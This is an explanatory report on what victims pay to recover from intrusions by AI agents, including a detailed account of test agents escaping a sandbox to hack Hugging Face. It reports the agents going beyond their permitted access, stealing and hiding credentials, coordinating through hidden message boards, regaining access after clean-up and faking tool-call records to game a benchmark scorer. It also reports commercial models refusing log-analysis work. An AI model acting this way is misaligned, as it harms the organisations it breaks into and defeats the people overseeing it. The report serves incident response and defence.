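# The cost of recovering from an intrusion by an AI agent

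## What a victim pays for after an intrusion

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a chain of actions with software tools, with little or no human direction between steps. An AI agent intrusion is a break-in to an organisation's computer systems in which agents carry out most of the steps. The term covers attacks by criminals who set agents on a target, as well as break-ins by agents that escape a laboratory test with no criminal involved. The victim has much the same work to do in either case. It has to find out what the intruder touched, shut the intruder out, restore its systems and pay for the downtime.

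### Who or what is breaking in

In many cases a human criminal directs the agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described several such cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). People chose the targets and looked over the stolen data, and agents did most of the work in between. One suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters used agents for nearly all of the work. The affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers, then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

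In other operations, the agent does almost all the work. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion case, captured by the security firm Sysdig, in which a language model handled the technical work from the first entry to the ransom note. The model encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. A person still picked the victim, set up the servers and supplied the login for the victim's database, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*.

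The remaining possibility is that a developer's own model leaves its test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models being tested for hacking skill had reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Five days earlier, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system.

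A directed agent differs only in degree from a nearly independent one. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a spying campaign in which a model did most of the tactical work and people stepped in at strategic moments. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* reports Anthropic's estimate of the model's share as 80 to 90 percent. A ransomware attack on European schools also seemed mixed. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu found a human operator at the keyboard for some parts of the attack and an agent running others.

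The main difference in what victims pay comes from who is responsible for the agent. A criminal may want money, and may come back. Clark found that in the JADEPUFFER case the agent generated a random encryption key and never stored or sent it, so nobody could have sold the victim its data back. A developer whose model has escaped makes no demand, and the victim can contact it, compare records and perhaps send it an invoice. The rest of the clean-up looks much the same in all of these cases.

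### From first alert to normal working

An imaginary wholesaler of plumbing parts has 300 employees, a warehouse and a web shop. Early on a Monday, while one of its administrators is asleep, its monitoring software flags that administrator's account for copying files from a server they never use.

The company's two IT staff cannot tell whether the intruder has reached one machine or all of them, so the company hires incident responders, specialists who investigate intrusions and direct the clean-up. The responders copy disks, collect logs and piece together a timeline. The company pays for this investigation by the hour from the first day.

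The company disconnects the warehouse system and the web shop on the responders' advice, although nobody has shown that the intruder touched either. Orders stop, drivers sit idle on full pay, and a few regular customers buy their boilers elsewhere. Business interruption is the income lost and extra expense borne while systems are down or impaired. The company will not reconnect its systems until the investigators can tell it what is safe, so a slow investigation costs it lost business as well as the investigators' fees.

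The company next has to replace its credentials. A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, access token, key or certificate. An intruder with an administrator's account could have read many of them, and the responders assume that it did. Credential rotation means issuing a new credential, moving every dependent system to it and cancelling the old one. The 300 staff passwords are easy to rotate. The key that links the web shop to the payment processor is harder, because it is also used in an old script that nobody remembers, and invoices stop going out when the company cancels the old key. Meanwhile, the responders look for footholds, which are hidden ways back in that an intruder leaves, such as an extra account.

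The responders have lost all trust in some servers and recommend rebuilding them, which means wiping each system and reinstalling it from a clean image, a copy known to be free of tampering. The data then has to be restored. The last good backup dates from Saturday, so two clerks spend the week re-entering Sunday's orders from emails.

The company also needs lawyers to decide whether it must notify customers and regulators. That depends on whether personal data left the company's systems, which can be hard to establish. In the JADEPUFFER case, the victim's data had already been copied to an outside server, according to a comment in the agent's code, but Clark found no evidence of this. A lawyer may well advise sending the notices anyway in such a case.

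Other people's claims for compensation come later. A builder whose job stalled because parts didn't arrive will want compensation, and so might any customer whose details turn up for sale. A plumbing wholesaler faces relatively few such claims. The software provider in the ShinyHunters case had about 200 customers whose data was taken through its systems, and each had a reason to start its own investigation and ask who should pay for it.

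Three months later, the board approves better monitoring and a second set of backups. The company would not have spent this money without the intrusion, but it is also buying protection it did not have before. Some people who publish loss figures count such improvements as a cost of the intrusion, and others do not.

### One sum for the whole bill

Leaving the improvements aside, everything the wholesaler has paid for fits into five terms:

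total cost = investigation + credentials + rebuilds and data + downtime + legal and third-party costs

Remediation, the technical work of removing the intruder and restoring trust in systems, covers only two of these terms, credentials and rebuilds and data. It is probably the smaller part of the cost, though it is what most people picture when they think of recovery. IBM (2026) put the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million across 602 organisations. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes about $3.18 million of that to lost business and to detection and escalation, which is roughly the investigation. IBM's headings do not line up exactly with the five terms (its lost business includes customers who leave for good and damage to reputation), but an estimate that covers only the technical work will still leave out most of the cost.

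The cost of recovery excludes stolen money and ransoms, because both are transfers to a criminal and neither tracks the work of recovery. If a clerk wires $200,000 to a fraudster, the company loses $200,000, but recovery may involve only changing one password. Such losses are common. *AI Accelerates Cyber Threat Landscape, Poses New Risks for Insurers and Businesses* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that a manager at the insurer Travelers told a conference that fraud and business email compromise make up about half of its cyber claims. In business email compromise, criminals use a hijacked or faked business account to divert payments. Paying a ransom may shorten the recovery, or it may achieve nothing, as it would have in the JADEPUFFER case.

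The five terms do not grow in the same way.

| Term | Grows mainly with | Roughly fixed part |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Systems touched; length of the intruder's stay | Hiring responders, first review |
| Credentials | Credentials exposed; systems that depend on them | Resetting the central account directory |
| Rebuilds and data | Machines to rebuild; data to restore | Preparing a clean environment |
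| Downtime | Days out of action | Very little |
| Legal and third-party costs | People and firms affected | Retaining lawyers, first filings |

A crude version of the sum makes the consequence easier to see. Let F be the fixed costs, n the number of systems touched, a the cost per system, t the days of disruption and b the loss per day. Then

total cost ≈ F + a·n + b·t

In an invented example, the wholesaler has an F of $100,000, 50 affected systems at $2,000 each, and a six-day stoppage at $50,000 a day, for a total of $500,000. If the intruder touches 100 systems and the responders still finish in six days, the total rises to only $600,000. If twice the systems also means twice the days, it rises to $900,000. The total therefore depends heavily on whether a wider intrusion also lengthens the stoppage, which depends on how much of the work people can do in parallel.

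Victims often publish the number of people whose data was exposed, but that number is a poor guide to what an intrusion costs. In *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gathered the costs of twelve very large incidents and found no strong relation between cost and the number of people exposed. It estimated a cost of $16 million for Yahoo's 2013 breach, which exposed about a billion people, and $375.5 million for the breach at the health insurer Anthem, which exposed 78.8 million.

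### Why published figures disagree

Estimates of the cost of a cyber attack differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, mostly for mundane reasons. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) argues that the estimates vary so widely, and researchers collect the data so inconsistently, that policymakers have trouble using any of it.

Estimates of what a breach costs still differ in what they count, and CISA found no standard list of what belongs in the total. In 2017, the Ponemon Institute, the research firm that also conducts IBM's yearly study, put the average US breach at $7.35 million. Without opportunity costs, such as lost customers and goodwill, the average for the same breaches was $3.3 million.

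Averages also mislead, because a few enormous losses raise them. In one commercial collection of 921 incidents that CISA reviewed, the mean cost was $7.84 million and the median, the cost of the middle case, was $250,000. CISA preferred medians for this reason. The median is more useful to the wholesaler, who wants to know what a typical incident costs, but an insurer that covers a thousand wholesalers needs the mean because it also has to pay for the rare enormous loss.

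Cost figures also differ in where they come from. A survey depends on what somebody in the company knows or guesses. Company accounts are stricter, but accounting rules don't count a lost sale as an expense. Some widely quoted figures come from modelling instead. The consultancy KPMG modelled the UK government's estimate of about £195,000 for a significant attack on a single business, which Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* reproduces. The UK government's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* explains that KPMG drew on a government survey, its own database of some 1,500 cost figures, and earlier publications, including CISA's review and IBM's report. The result is roughly a twentieth of IBM's average, even though IBM's work went into it. Because one estimate can draw on another, two published figures can agree without being independent.

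The reported cost also depends on how insurance is counted. Suppose the wholesaler's recovery costs $500,000 and its insurer pays $350,000. The gross loss is $500,000, the loss net of insurance is $150,000, and the insurer records a payment of $350,000. All three figures are correct, and any of them could be reported as the cost of the attack. Among the main datasets in CISA's review, one built from insurers' claims and case records gave the lowest figures, with a mean of $394,000 and a median of $56,000. This is probably largely because of the mix of businesses in the dataset. In the following year's edition, 1,011 of the 1,201 cases were small or medium-sized businesses.

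The largest gap is between the victim's loss and the total loss to everyone affected. The September 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover illustrates this, whatever tools the attackers used. The company reported £196 million of expenses from the attack in its July to September results, according to teiss' *Cyberattack Drains £196m From JLR’s Quarterly Results*. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit group that tracks major incidents, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion, nearly ten times as much. Its estimate ranged from £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and excluded any ransom, according to ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack*.

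Both numbers can be right. The centre counted incident response, rebuilding IT systems, and business interruption at the carmaker and along its supply chain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. The attack affected around 5,000 organisations, and analysts expected more than half of the total to fall on Jaguar Land Rover itself, according to City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack*. Even half of £1.9 billion is far more than £196 million, partly because the production halt lasted five weeks from 1 September and so ran past the end of the quarter, and partly because cars that weren't built are missing revenue, not an expense. The UK government has warned, in a report quoted by the Scottish political magazine Holyrood, that counting only the victim's immediate costs understates the damage to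 the economy. The wider count is reasonable for a government, but a company estimating its own recovery costs should use the narrower figure and add the sales it would lose.

None of these figures is specific to intrusions by AI agents. The closest is IBM's finding that "AI-enabled" breaches cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than breaches overall. That difference doesn't measure the added cost of facing an agent, because IBM describes these attacks as mostly deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware. The category would include a faked video call from a finance director, and it may include few cases of an agent working through a network. Some of the difference may also reflect which industries were attacked. Of the AI-driven attacks in the study, 62 percent hit critical infrastructure, with a heavy concentration in financial services and energy, and breaches in financial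 services averaged $6.3 million.

So the comparison has to start from the individual recovery costs, and it depends on two questions. Does an AI agent make a single recovery more expensive, by affecting more systems or keeping them down longer? And does it make recoveries more frequent, or cause many to happen at once, which insurers treat as a separate risk from the size of any one claim?

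## Finding out what the intruder touched

Recovery starts with scoping, or working out which systems and credentials the intruder reached and what it did with them. The result determines what the victim has to replace and rebuild, and so how many systems to count in the cost. It also strongly affects how many days the victim loses.

### How responders establish the scope

Responders first preserve the evidence by copying logs and disks to somewhere the intruder can't reach. They do this before anyone starts cleaning, because rebuilding a machine destroys whatever the intruder left on it. Most systems also overwrite their logs after a limited time, and a short-lived cloud server's records may disappear when it shuts down.

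They then merge the logs into one timeline. They work from the alert back to the point of entry and forward to the last thing the intruder did.

Responders build the list of affected systems from that timeline. At the plumbing wholesaler, they begin with the administrator's account and the server it copied files from. They identify every credential stored on that server and every system those credentials open, then search those systems' logs for signs that the credentials were used. They add any system with such signs to the list and repeat the process with the credentials stored on it. They stop when a round adds no new systems.

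Deciding which systems to trust is the hard part. Responders may be able to show that the intruder logged in to the warehouse server and that a network barrier kept it out of the payroll system. For many other systems, they know only that the intruder had a working password. The logs show no login, perhaps because the intruder never logged in or because the logs don't go back far enough.

A wrong guess in either direction costs money. Using the invented figures from earlier, the wholesaler pays $2,000 for each system it cleans unnecessarily and $50,000 for each extra day it stays closed while the responders decide. If they clear a system that the intruder still controls, the wholesaler may have to repeat much of a $500,000 recovery.

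### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best documented recovery from an AI agent intrusion followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company published a short disclosure on 16 July and a detailed technical timeline on 27 July. The same day, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written with input from Hugging Face. OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, published its own technical report on 26 August.

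The agents were trying to get the answers to ExploitGym, a set of benchmark tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents had to work in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet, but from 8 July they got out through a flaw in the internal service that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. Breached.Company, a site that covers data breaches, says about 700 agents took part in the attack.

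Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. They run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the timeline summary that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The daily counts come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
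|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox, setting up outside it |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's server clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, leaving footholds, tidying up |

Hatagale points out in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for only about two and a half of these days. They got in through software that automatically opens the datasets users upload. A malicious dataset made one of the processing machines return its own local files, including credentials. Later that Saturday, the agents were running commands on such machines, and in under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrative access across several server clusters. OpenAI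 counted 41 processing workers on which the agents ran code.

The stolen credentials widened the scope of the investigation more than the number of machines did. Breached.Company reports that one stored record contained 136 keys. According to noze, Hugging Face had also mistakenly given a single shared credential administrative rights across several clusters, so whoever stole it controlled all of them. The agents also took a signing key, which let them issue valid identity tokens. Responders can usually list stolen tokens and cancel them, but no list is complete when an intruder can make new ones, so responders have to distrust everything that accepts tokens signed with that key.

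Hugging Face could have stopped the attack sooner. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, correctly linked the signals of an attack but, according to Hatagale, didn't raise the alert's priority, so nobody on call was paged. Because 44 percent of the recovered actions took place on the Saturday, even a few hours of delay that day probably added a lot to the clean-up. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

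The security team cut off the agents' network access on the Monday. It fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their footholds, and replaced the credentials it knew they had taken. It then began replacing others as a precaution. The company also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

When Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, it still didn't know whether the agents had reached customers' data. It recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. The advice was sensible, but it created work for many people who had probably lost nothing.

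Hugging Face did all of this without knowing who had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a worried customer asking whether its data was affected. Three days later, while investigating a break-in on its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that two had already been replaced. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that this was how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. The files included stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already identified, which gave it an independent check on its scoping that victims of criminals seldom get.

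### What Hugging Face lost

The agents gained administrative access, but Hugging Face lost little. According to its timeline, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related benchmark. They also read some operational records of search queries. noze reports that they read an internal database without changing it, and that network records ruled out bulk copying. Hugging Face's published software packages matched their expected digital fingerprints, and the company found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

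The agents also did little deliberate damage. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud provider, they sent it as a dry run, which simulates the action without performing it. An intruder seeking a ransom would have encrypted or deleted data, which Hugging Face would also have had to restore. The case is therefore good evidence on what it takes to investigate and rebuild after an AI agent intrusion, but poor evidence on the cost of lost data.

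Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a statement such as "no unauthorized package shipped" doesn't mean the intruder was unable to change the packages. In this case, it could change some source code. OpenAI's August report describes an agent that modified a private repository and opened a draft change but never merged it into the main code. The agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private repositories.

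Hugging Face appears not to have published how much money or staff time its recovery took. Its disclosure mentions teams working "around the clock", and more than 130 people signed the technical timeline alongside its four main authors, according to noze. That suggests a large effort, but the time each signatory spent on the response may have ranged from an afternoon to two weeks.

The only large sum made public is the $100 million of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide. He wanted it for building cyber defences, so the figure isn't an estimate of the damage. OpenAI had not agreed to the request by 27 July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* (2026). Four days later Delangue spoke of "good conversations" with OpenAI, but Novak (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It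 Does Want $100 Million* that it was unclear whether anything would come of them. No payment appears to have been announced since. A lawsuit that OpenAI calls meritless has brought the question of who is liable to court, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

### Why the evidence was hard to read

Most of the 17,600 actions failed. The agents would try a route, hit an obstacle, switch to another route and later return to the first. Responders can't skip the failures, because a failed login still shows which password the intruder held, and an attempt that looks like a failure may have partly worked. Hugging Face described the successful path as "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*).

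Human intruders make mistakes too, but they have reasons to avoid notice, and they get tired. Investigators also rely on the fact that they tend to act with a purpose. If a human intruder returns to a system, it probably contains something they want. The agents at Hugging Face, however, often repeated steps that had already worked. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, the Cloud Security Alliance suggested that agents working in parallel had failed to coordinate, or that an agent had lost track of what it had done. A responder who assumes every repeated login had a purpose will waste a lot of time.

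The logs also contained thousands of lines of incoherent text, and skilled attacks were mixed with malformed or pointless commands. The Cloud Security Alliance lists "hallucinated log artifacts", or traces of things a model made up, among the signs of an AI-driven attack. An agent's note that it has copied a database is only weak evidence that it copied anything. The JADEPUFFER investigators had the same problem with the comment about stolen data in the agent's code. Responders have to check each claim against a record the agent didn't write, such as the volume of traffic leaving the network.

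The worst confusion came from code for the benchmark's hacking exercises, which the agents had scattered across Hugging Face's infrastructure. Responders struggled to tell it from real rootkits. A rootkit is malware that hides deep in a system, often by altering the tools an investigator would use to look for it. Once responders suspect one, they can't rely on anything the machine reports about itself, so inspecting it further may not show whether a rootkit is there.

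Hugging Face rebuilt any system it had doubts about, because the responders couldn't tell which ones the agents had tampered with. It ended up rebuilding about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. It is unclear how much of that third the agents had tampered with.

Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, defended this approach in a piece for the security training organisation SANS. He argues that reinstalling from a copy known to be good is better than trying to reconstruct an attack path that may be partly hallucinated. This is convincing for a company like Hugging Face, which runs much of its software on interchangeable cloud machines. It is less convincing for the wholesaler, whose warehouse system has had fifteen years of undocumented adjustments, and the choice between rebuilding and inspecting depends on what each costs. Rebuilding also doesn't replace all of the scoping,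 because the lawyers still need to know whose data the intruder read on the old server, and any stolen passwords still have to be cancelled.

The agents had also disguised their traffic by compressing and scrambling it. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets in them. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the scrambling scheme and decoding the traffic. If it had stopped at the simple search, its list of exposed secrets would have left those out, though its precautionary rotation might have happened to replace some of them.

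Some of the agents' carelessness helped the defenders. The agents often left behind the keys they had used to encrypt files, which made parts of the forensic work easier. Hugging Face also retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside server they had used as a base, and used them to reconstruct the timeline. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, describes more than 500 files that the company found in public repositories, where the agents had left them. Most victims will have less evidence to work with. If a criminal rents a server and wipes it afterwards, only the victim's own records remain.

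### Reading the logs with AI

One analyst reading 17,600 actions by hand, at two minutes each, would need nearly 590 hours, or almost fifteen working weeks. A team of ten could finish in about seven working days if dividing the work added no time, but the systems might have to stay offline while they read.

Hugging Face gave most of this work to its own AI agents, which reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days, but nobody ran the two methods side by side. The estimate probably covers only a first pass, since the company had a general account of the attack by 16 July, three days after the intruder's last action, but didn't publish the full reconstruction until 27 July. A victim needs the first pass most urgently because it shows which credentials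 to cancel.

Hugging Face first sent its logs to leading commercial models hosted by their developers, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the task. To analyse an attack, a responder has to submit the attacker's real commands and malicious code, and the developers' safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an exploit from someone launching one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't similarly restricted, because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test.

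Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so no outside provider could block the requests. GLM-5.2 recovered the scrambling scheme and decoded the agents' hidden traffic, which produced much of the fuller list of stolen secrets. The logs also stayed on Hugging Face's own servers. Attack logs are full of live credentials, and sending them to another company during a break-in creates a further exposure that somebody has to assess.

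Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do this because it hosts AI models for a living, and so had the hardware and engineers to set up a large model in the middle of an emergency. The wholesaler has neither, and would have to hope that its incident responders did. Hugging Face and Lee advise companies to choose and test such a model before they need it. For a small firm, this probably means asking the responders which model they use and whether it will read malicious code, preferably before signing the contract.

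AI analysis can also be expensive and wrong. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. Three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000, Breached.Company reports. They found these agents "often unreliable", and some adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading.

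That $400,000 is not a direct estimate of what an ordinary victim would pay, because the researchers wanted to know why some 1,200 agents had acted as they did, while a victim mostly wants to know what the intruder touched. It does show that machine reading costs money and that people still have to check the results. A mistaken summary in a research report can be corrected, but during a recovery it can lead responders to reconnect a server that the intruder still controls.

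AI therefore adds to the cost of an investigation in one way and reduces it in another. In a statement quoted by Fortune, Hugging Face warned of an increase in "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret", but it also found a much cheaper way to interpret that evidence. If an agent takes twenty times as many actions as a human intruder, and software reads the record of each one for a twentieth of the price, the total cost of reading stays the same. Nobody has published good figures for either ratio. At Hugging Face, the cheaper method seems to have kept the first investigation short despite the volume of evidence.

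AI could sort thousands of events quickly, but it did much less to remove doubt. The responders still couldn't say with confidence whether a suspicious piece of code was a rootkit or a leftover from a hacking exercise, and they rebuilt the machine anyway. So an intrusion by AI agents may add less to the cost of investigating than one would expect from the number of log entries, and more to the cost of rebuilding.

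### Signs that the scope is wrong

The clearest sign that responders missed something is an unexplained login after they thought they had shut the intruder out. OpenAI's own network provides an example. The agents had broken into OpenAI's package service before they reached Hugging Face, and on 4 July their activity overloaded the service and took it offline. The next day, OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised account and evidence that the intruder had administrator-level control. They took the service down, cancelled the agents' credentials, and blocked the routes the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

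The responders had found the technical damage but missed that the agents had been using the service as a message board to share credentials and techniques with one another. OpenAI says the leaders of the response didn't see the significance of this at the time. On 8 July, the agents set up a new message board in a different part of the same service.

On 19 July, agents running on another model found a signing key and the code for using it, which agents in the earlier attack had left in a part of the service that anyone on the network could read. They used the key and code to create a new administrator token, which the service accepted. They didn't need to find a new flaw or keep a hidden program running.

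Gaps in the logs are harder to notice, because responders have to look for missing records. A server that normally records a thousand events an hour but has none between two and four in the morning deserves attention, even if the other records look innocent. At Hugging Face, the agents joined the company's private network using software set to write nothing to disk and send no logs to its maker, according to Breached.Company. The figure of 17,600 counts only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, so the true number may be higher.

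A complete log can also be wrong. METR and Redwood found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, an agent had faked a tool call, so the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The agents were trying to fool the benchmark's scorer, but the same trick would fool an investigator who relied on that record alone. Responders can guard against this by comparing records from independent systems. One of the records must be wrong if, for example, the server's log shows a harmless command at the same moment that the network's log shows a large upload.

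The other warning sign is a list of affected systems that keeps growing after the company has announced that the intrusion is contained. Some growth is normal, because each round of scoping is meant to find more systems. Hugging Face's public account changed slightly. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem mentioned three partially accessed datasets, the company's timeline gave five, and a month later OpenAI added the four private code repositories. These additions didn't alter the overall picture, and they may partly reflect different ways of counting.

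At OpenAI the growth was more serious. On 5 July responders were dealing with one compromised service. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, but six days later it found another version still running.

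Outsiders can't easily check whether such a list is complete. Fortune reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which left out both the first clean-up and the break-in of 19 July. A company that hires investigators can make the same mistake by limiting which dates or servers they examine. If the intruder arrived a week before the agreed period, the report could be accurate about that period and still miss a foothold the intruder has on the network.

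After the second discovery, OpenAI wiped the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began a full rebuild of the affected cluster, along with its database and storage. Some of this work would probably have been necessary anyway, because the agents had also found new flaws in the meantime. But on 5 July the problem was limited to one package service, and a fuller account of what the agents were doing there might have kept it from spreading.

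## Replacing credentials and removing hidden access

One missed credential can undo a clean-up, as OpenAI's leftover signing key showed. To shut an intruder out, responders have to cancel every credential it holds and remove every foothold it has planted. They have to coordinate the two jobs, because an intruder can use any password that still works to plant new footholds, or use a remaining foothold to steal the new passwords.

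### How a rotation works

A careful rotation has seven steps:

1. List the credentials the intruder could have read, and the people and programs that use each one.
2. Rank them by privilege, or how much each one allows its holder to do, and start at the top.
3. Issue a new credential while the old one still works.
4. Switch every dependent system to the new credential.
5. Cancel the old one.
6. Test that the dependent systems still work and that the old credential doesn't.
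7. Watch for anyone trying to use the old credential.

The ranking matters because powerful credentials give access to weaker ones. If the wholesaler resets its staff passwords while the intruder still controls the central directory, the intruder can get back into the accounts. The last step, watching for attempts to use cancelled credentials, costs little. Nobody should be using these credentials, so any attempt comes from either a forgotten program or the intruder, and the responders want to know about both.

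Rotating credentials can also cause outages. In *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, Jones describes how engineers at Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites, broke the company's storage service during a routine rotation. They created a new pair of credentials at 19:49, installed it at 20:19 and deleted the old pair at 20:37. They had left an option out of the installation command, so the new pair went to a development copy of the service, and deleting the old pair left the live service without working credentials. For 67 minutes, all attempts to store data and about 35 percent of attempts to read it failed.

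The errors began an hour after Cloudflare's engineers deleted the old credentials, which made the cause harder to find. The engineers suspected that the new credentials were spreading slowly, so they created another pair and sent it to the wrong place too. Cloudflare now makes engineers confirm from the logs which credential the live service is using before they delete the old one. Its engineers rotate this credential regularly, whereas a company recovering from an intrusion has to rotate hundreds in a hurry, including some it may never have changed before.

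### Why some credentials take longer than others

Staff passwords are the easiest credentials to replace. The central directory can require everyone to choose a new password at the next login, and most of the remaining work is helping people who get locked out. Each password normally has one user, who will report the problem at once if it stops working.

A service account is an account that a program uses to log in to another system. Its password may be stored in the settings of a dozen programs, in a forgotten script, or with a supplier. If responders change the password but miss one of these places, nobody may notice until a monthly payroll job fails. Responders have to search code and login records to find everything that uses the account, and the records may not go back far enough to show a program that logs in once a year.

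A signing key lets a system sign tokens, certificates or software so that other systems accept them. To replace the key, the victim has to make every system that checks those signatures trust the new key and reject the old one. Everything signed with the old key then stops working, including what the victim legitimately issued. Windows networks keep such a key in an internal account called krbtgt, and use it to protect login tickets across the whole network. Administrators have to reset it twice, because the directory still accepts the previous key after one reset. The second reset has to wait for the first to finish, which can take a long time on a large network, according to CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021).

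A session token keeps a user logged in without asking for the password again. An administrator can often cancel all of a service's tokens with one command, which forces everyone to log in again. The main danger is forgetting to do this, because on many services a token keeps working after the password changes. CISA tells agencies to cancel all their Microsoft cloud tokens, but only after securing their most privileged accounts, because an intruder who still had an administrator's account could obtain new tokens.

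Many companies keep their service credentials in a secrets manager, a program that stores passwords and keys and supplies them to the software that needs them. This normally makes credentials easier to replace, because the company has a list of them and one place to make changes. But an intruder with administrative access to the secrets manager can read everything in it. The company then has to replace every credential stored there, unless an access log that the intruder couldn't alter shows which ones the intruder read. It has to secure the secrets manager before replacing any credentials, or the intruder can read the new ones.

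### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

A more serious incident at Cloudflare, in November 2023, began because the company had not replaced all its exposed credentials. After attackers stole credentials from Okta, which manages logins for other companies, Cloudflare had to replace thousands of its own, but it missed four. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff did not replace the credentials for one service token and three service accounts because they believed nobody was using them.

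An intruder, probably working for a government, began trying the credentials on 14 November, almost four weeks after the Okta theft. The next day it reached Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. On 16 November it created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep its access if Cloudflare disabled the service account. On 22 November it installed remote-control software on the server. The intruder also read internal tickets about rotating secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta theft. Because an intruder may be able to read internal communications like these, CISA tells agencies to plan an eviction over separate channels.

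Cloudflare's security team received an alert at 16:00 on 23 November. It disabled the service account after 35 minutes and the fake employee account 48 minutes after that. It removed the remote-control software at 11:59 the next day, about 20 hours after the alert and 75 minutes after the intruder was last active.

The larger clean-up ran from 27 November to 5 January. Cloudflare rotated more than 5,000 production credentials, checked 4,893 systems for signs of tampering, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. It also sent equipment from a new data centre in São Paulo back to the manufacturers. They found nothing wrong with it, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway.

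As far as Cloudflare and its outside investigators could tell, the intruder had reached one server and the office software on it. Cloudflare did the rest of the recovery work because it couldn't rule out having missed something in its logs. It didn't publish the cost, and some of the work was improvement it would have wanted anyway. Still, the work was the company's highest priority for more than a month, and replacing the four credentials in October would probably have avoided nearly all of it.

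### Evicting the intruder in stages or all at once

Responders can remove an intruder's access as they find it, or prepare quietly and remove everything in one operation. Cloudflare successfully removed its intruder in stages over 20 hours. A staged eviction starts reducing the damage immediately, and the company can keep most of its business open. If replacing a credential breaks something, the staff know which change to undo.

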